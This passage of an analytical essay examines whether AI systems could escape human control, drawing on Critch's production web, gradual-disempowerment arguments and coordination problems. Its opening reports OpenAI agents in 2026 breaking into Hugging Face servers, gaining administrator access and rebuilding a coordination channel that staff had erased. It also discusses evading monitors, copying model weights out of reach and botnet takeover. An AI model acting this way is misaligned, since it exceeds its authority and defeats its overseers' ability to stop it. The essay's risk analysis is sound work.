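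OpenAI could still stop the agents. Once it noticed them, it ended their runs, then deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. Activity against Hugging Face had already dropped sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended at once for reasons the investigators could not establish. The group also depended on OpenAI to start new agents, whereas an ant colony raises its own workers and Bitcoin attracts new miners by paying them.

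Erasing the board would not have been enough. Staff had done so in July without understanding what it was for, and agents soon built another. Agents that can make their own connections differ from power stations, which do not run new lines to one another after an engineer cuts the old ones. An operator who removes a link between such agents has to keep watching for new ones or stop the agents.

The parts seem to have been manageable one at a time, but nobody was managing them properly. OpenAI found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and software its customers get. Its monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had not applied them to these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that OpenAI failed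 to act on. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Melman made much the same complaint about runaway weapons, and it applies here because people at OpenAI decided which safeguards to leave off.

OpenAI lost weeks of research to the pauses, but its customers could use its products throughout. Nobody relied on the agents it stopped. The incident therefore provides little evidence about the superorganism argument's central case, in which people depend too heavily on a technology to stop using it.

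The judgement that people could stop the agents depends on how quickly people notice a problem. In July, agents had administrator access to several parts of Hugging Face's system by the day after they first ran commands on its servers, and OpenAI's alert came a week later. In September the alert took minutes, and the delay came afterwards. Stopping the agents within two and a half hours would have prevented most of the damage in July, but it would be too slow against agents that could do the same damage in ten minutes, unless the automatic stop worked. This response would also fail if agents could hide from the monitors, which is why the weakness METR and Redwood reported in October is more worrying than it sounds.

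Copies outside OpenAI's reach would matter even more. A model is a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run it. If agents had sent the files elsewhere, OpenAI could not have ended the incident by switching off its own computers. OpenAI's account mentions no such copy, and the company had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its understanding of the events. But as Redwood Research points out, the METR investigation did not cover events after 13 July, so it left out the six days in which agents gained administrator access at OpenAI.

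A summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* says METR had judged early in the year that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments, but could not make them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic and has called for slower development across the industry, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like July's could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He may be wrong about the date or the danger. Most hijacked computers could not run a large model, so the agents directing the botnet would need data centres, whose owners could shut the agents down. People would lose the ability to stop the agents if copies could find new machines faster than owners and governments shut the old ones down.

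## An economy run by AI systems: the slow version of the argument

OpenAI could end its agents' attack in July 2026 by switching off its own computers, because nobody relied on what the agents were doing. The slow version of the superorganism argument describes a future in which AI systems attack nobody but do so much of the world's work that people cannot switch them off. In the earlier cases of power grids, coal mines and blockchains, people could stop the system by walking away, because it needed them to run and repair it. An economy run by AI systems might not need people at all, which would remove that safeguard.

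### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 blog post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about what he calls the production web:

1. Companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all their work.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so most of them automate.
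3. Automated companies in construction, utilities and raw materials trade more and more with one another. Together they can eventually make everything they need.
4. The software learns engineering, including how to improve itself. Within a few years, programs and robots replace the staff, who get generous retirement packages.
5. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies pay one another in digital currencies. Auditors lose the records they used to rely on.
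6. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so hardly anyone can show in court that the companies harm consumers.
7. People realise that the companies are not working towards human survival. But the factories are now well defended and supply people's basic needs, so people cannot stop them.
8. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

During the third and fourth steps, the companies stop needing people, while people still need the companies. This shift to one-sided dependence would be the kind of threshold the superorganism argument requires, although counting links would not detect it.

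The seventh step gives two reasons why people cannot stop the web, but only their dependence on it fits a story without a rebellion. If a factory's machines keep its owners out, the machines have rebelled in the ordinary sense. If the owners can walk in and switch everything off but would then go hungry, they are in the same position as the city without lorries. In another version of the story, governments could close the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. This version is more plausible, because people do fight for their livelihoods.

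### A walk to a restaurant

Critch uses the production web to illustrate a "robust agent-agnostic process", a process that continues regardless of who carries out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but the group still reaches the restaurant if others take their place.

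He then retells the production web twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate to avoid falling behind. In the bank version, governments demand more detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries then have to do the same or fall behind. All the versions end the same way because slower companies keep losing business to faster ones. This has already happened on a small scale in Bitcoin mining, when miners elsewhere replaced those who left China.

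Critch declines to treat such a process as an agent, so he avoids the difficulty Haff had with the technosphere's "purpose". His concept also implies that it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one walker to skip the restaurant, and easier to change the rules for every company than to hold one company back. The process is robust only against the loss of some participants, and if all the walkers agree to go home, nobody arrives at the restaurant.

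### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and voters may be losing their influence as these steps unfold, so they might not be able to intervene before the seventh. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or by boycotting a company, but institutions also look after people because they need people's work. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

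In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore make what people want, and the wages they pay let people buy it. If AI systems do the work, most people lose their wages and companies have less reason to serve them.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore its citizens, and the same might be true of one funded by taxes on AI companies. Its machines would also carry out an order to fire on protesters that soldiers might refuse. Culture has depended on people too, since an idea that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea.

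These changes can reinforce one another. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can lobby for looser rules and grow richer still. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might become richer while this happens. Suppose people direct 95 per cent of an economy and AI systems direct 5 per cent, and that the human-directed part grows by 2 per cent a year and the AI-directed part by 10 per cent. After fifty years, the human-directed part is 2.7 times its original size, but its share of the economy has fallen to about 30 per cent, without any single year looking like a turning point.

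The comparison with oil states gives the argument some support, but Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. So institutions can keep serving people whose labour they don't need, at least while elections still decide who governs. We don't know whether they would do so if almost nobody worked.

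### Collapse, and a collective mind

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also describes a slow route to catastrophe. She calls a catastrophe decisive if it is caused by an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a country might survive manipulation, cyberattacks or job losses alone, but together they could leave it unable to cope with a shock.

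Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles the hour in Ohio when one power line after another failed. It is closer to Manheim's fragile world than to the production web because civilisation breaks down in it, whereas in Kulveit's scenario civilisation may keep running with nobody in charge. The difference matters for policy because backup systems make a collapse less likely but may also make an automated economy harder to switch off.

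The philosopher Schneider argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) that very capable AI systems will join with search engines, apps and connected devices into one or more "global brains", and that their users will become parts of them. She describes these brains as collective minds that process information and develop goals, and thinks one is likely within five to ten years, though hard to detect. Her argument doesn't show that the users would lose control, since people who exchange information with a network through their phones can usually put the phones down. Her more useful point is what she calls the AI Megasystem Control Problem. Services from different companies may combine into a system that nobody designed, and methods for making one AI system safe may not work on the combined system, whether or not it has a mind.

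### When trade stops protecting people

People who own land and factories might hope that trade will protect them after their work has lost its value. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that property and contract rights protect people only while an AI gains more by respecting those rights than by breaking them. In simplified form, people are safe while

D + C > s

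where D is what the AI would lose without people, C is what a conflict would cost it, and s is the share of resources that people need.

Suppose people need 10 units of resources that an AI could take. If the AI gains 8 units from working with people and would lose 5 in a conflict, it would lose 13 to gain 10, so it leaves them alone. If better robots reduce its gain from working with people to 4, it would lose only 9, so it does better by taking the resources. That gain can fall slowly for years, but the AI's incentive reverses once the gain drops below 5.

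But this threshold applies to an AI that wants the resources for itself and would take them, so it belongs to a conflict scenario. The paper also covers an AI that outbids people for land and energy. That could happen lawfully, but only if the AI had money to spend on its own behalf. The slow version therefore depends on who owns the machines and whether the machines serve their owners.

### Would loyal systems warn their owners?

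Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), pressed this point in his comments on Critch's post. He could not see why the shareholders in the story end up with nothing. He argued that a loyal automated chief executive would warn the board where the company was heading and, if food ran short, would work as hard to feed its owners as it did to buy steel. In his view, a system that carries on when it knows its actions will kill its owners is disloyal, even if its monthly reports please them. The harm would then come from disloyal individual systems, and the links between companies would explain little of it.

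Critch replied that loyalty comes in degrees. A board might let its automated chief executive consult it less often because meetings slow the company down. The board would prefer that all companies keep holding these meetings, but it doesn't want to be the only one that does. Each board approves every small loss of oversight, and the companies gradually move away from what any of the boards wanted.

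This is a believable account of how oversight weakens, but how far it weakens depends on the size of the advantage gained by ignoring human values. In an example based on one of Christiano's, most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. If wealth grows in proportion to what they reinvest, her fortune has grown about 6,900-fold by the time theirs has grown 10,000-fold, so she has lost less than a third of her share. On these figures, looking after people is a small handicap. Critch thinks the advantage of ignoring human values would be much larger in the early years, when companies and countries are racing to automate.

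Another commenter, Carl Shulman, pointed out that a few governments control most of the world's economy and weapons. If loyal AI advisers told them that competition was about to kill everyone, these governments could force companies to slow down, much as they have avoided nuclear war. This is a strong reply to the end of Critch's story but a weaker one to the beginning, when the danger is still uncertain but companies are sure to profit. At that stage, a president might not want to act on a loyal adviser's warning.

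### Owners, voters and kings

Tom Davidson makes a related criticism of Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025. He argues that even if wages disappear, people will by default still own the machines. Their income would grow, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people. He doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would compete until they had lost everything, particularly with truthful AI systems to warn them. He guesses that a future in which loyal AI systems leave every human powerless is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disloyal systems.

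The two futures may feel much the same to someone with no job and no shares, but the difference matters to the superorganism argument. If a few owners can still switch the economy off, it isn't beyond human control. In that case, most people have lost control of it to other people, which is what Melman suspected about runaway weapons.

The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes letting AI systems act through a special kind of corporation. One objection is that such corporations might come to control much of the economy. In reply, the paper relies on voters rather than owners, arguing that people would still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

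In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit calls this pattern of reply a shell game. Economists trust the state to correct the market, and others trust culture to correct the state, but all of these institutions are losing their need for people at the same time. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but in a fully automated economy everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may go hungry if he loses his pension. Kulveit adds that formal power can become empty. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it.

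David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, uses similar examples in an interview posted by Wilbin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads.

The kings are a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and his son James II fled the country in 1688. Organised opponents took the kings' power, so by analogy AI systems would have to take ours. The aristocrats are a better example, since most kept their land while it became a smaller part of the economy. But they lost influence to other people, and many stayed rich.

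Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs also strike, protest and vote for new parties, and organised resistance has changed the course of past technologies. He is right that a forecast should include such resistance, but he is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and argue that surveillance and automated police could make it ineffective. Opposition also doesn't guarantee a good result. Jedlička himself thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives.

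None of these writers has shown that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence with no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence or temporary delegation alone does not meet this definition. A society that hands most decisions to machines could still take them back if its members kept the necessary skills and legal powers.

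### Can competitors agree to slow down?

The argument's weakest step is the claim that competition prevents everyone from stopping. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year when both keep people in charge of important decisions. If only one drops this check, it earns 14 and its rival earns 4. If both drop it, accidents drive away customers and each earns 7. In any single year, a company earns more by dropping the check, whatever its rival does.

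But companies compete year after year. If each will drop its checks for good once it catches the other cheating, a cheat gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in every later one. Cheating is then unprofitable as long as companies value each year's profit at more than about 57 per cent of the previous year's. If catching a cheat takes seven years, as it did with CFC-11, the figure rises to about 92 per cent. And if the first cheat can drive its rival out of business for good, as a domain with modern rifles could overthrow the Japanese government, the threat of retaliation won't deter it. So whether competition defeats an agreement depends on how quickly companies detect cheating and how much a cheat can win.

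The events of 2026 are an early test. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Industry employees also backed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who don't by themselves slow development, and Altman promised to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

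On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force. President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI* (2026), and he had already said the country would not slow down. Google announced a new leading model on 30 September, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

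Rival executives could evidently agree in public that they were moving too fast, so ignorance of one another's worries was not the main obstacle to slowing down. Competition among them helps to explain why none promised a long pause alone, though OpenAI's 11-day pause shows that a company can manage a short one. It does not explain why the US government declined to slow all its companies at once, since that would have put none of them at a disadvantage to the others. Rivalry with China might explain that, but in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks.

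So far, the evidence shows unwillingness more clearly than inability. A few weeks is also a short trial compared with the thirteen years between chemists' first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol.

### How much firms rely on AI agents

Companies are adopting agents quickly, but they are a long way from the production web. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. That is weak support for Critch's second step, because a decisive advantage from automation should be raising profits at more companies. Smaller firms have been slower to adopt AI of any kind. The share of all American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to census figures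 in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

These surveys measure how much companies use agents, not how much they depend on them. A company that uses agents every day may lose only some convenience without them, while one that uses a single agent for payments may be unable to pay its suppliers if it stops. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. Companies could test dependence more directly by switching their agents off for a day or a week and seeing which work their staff can still do, much as grid operators test whether a power station can start without outside electricity.
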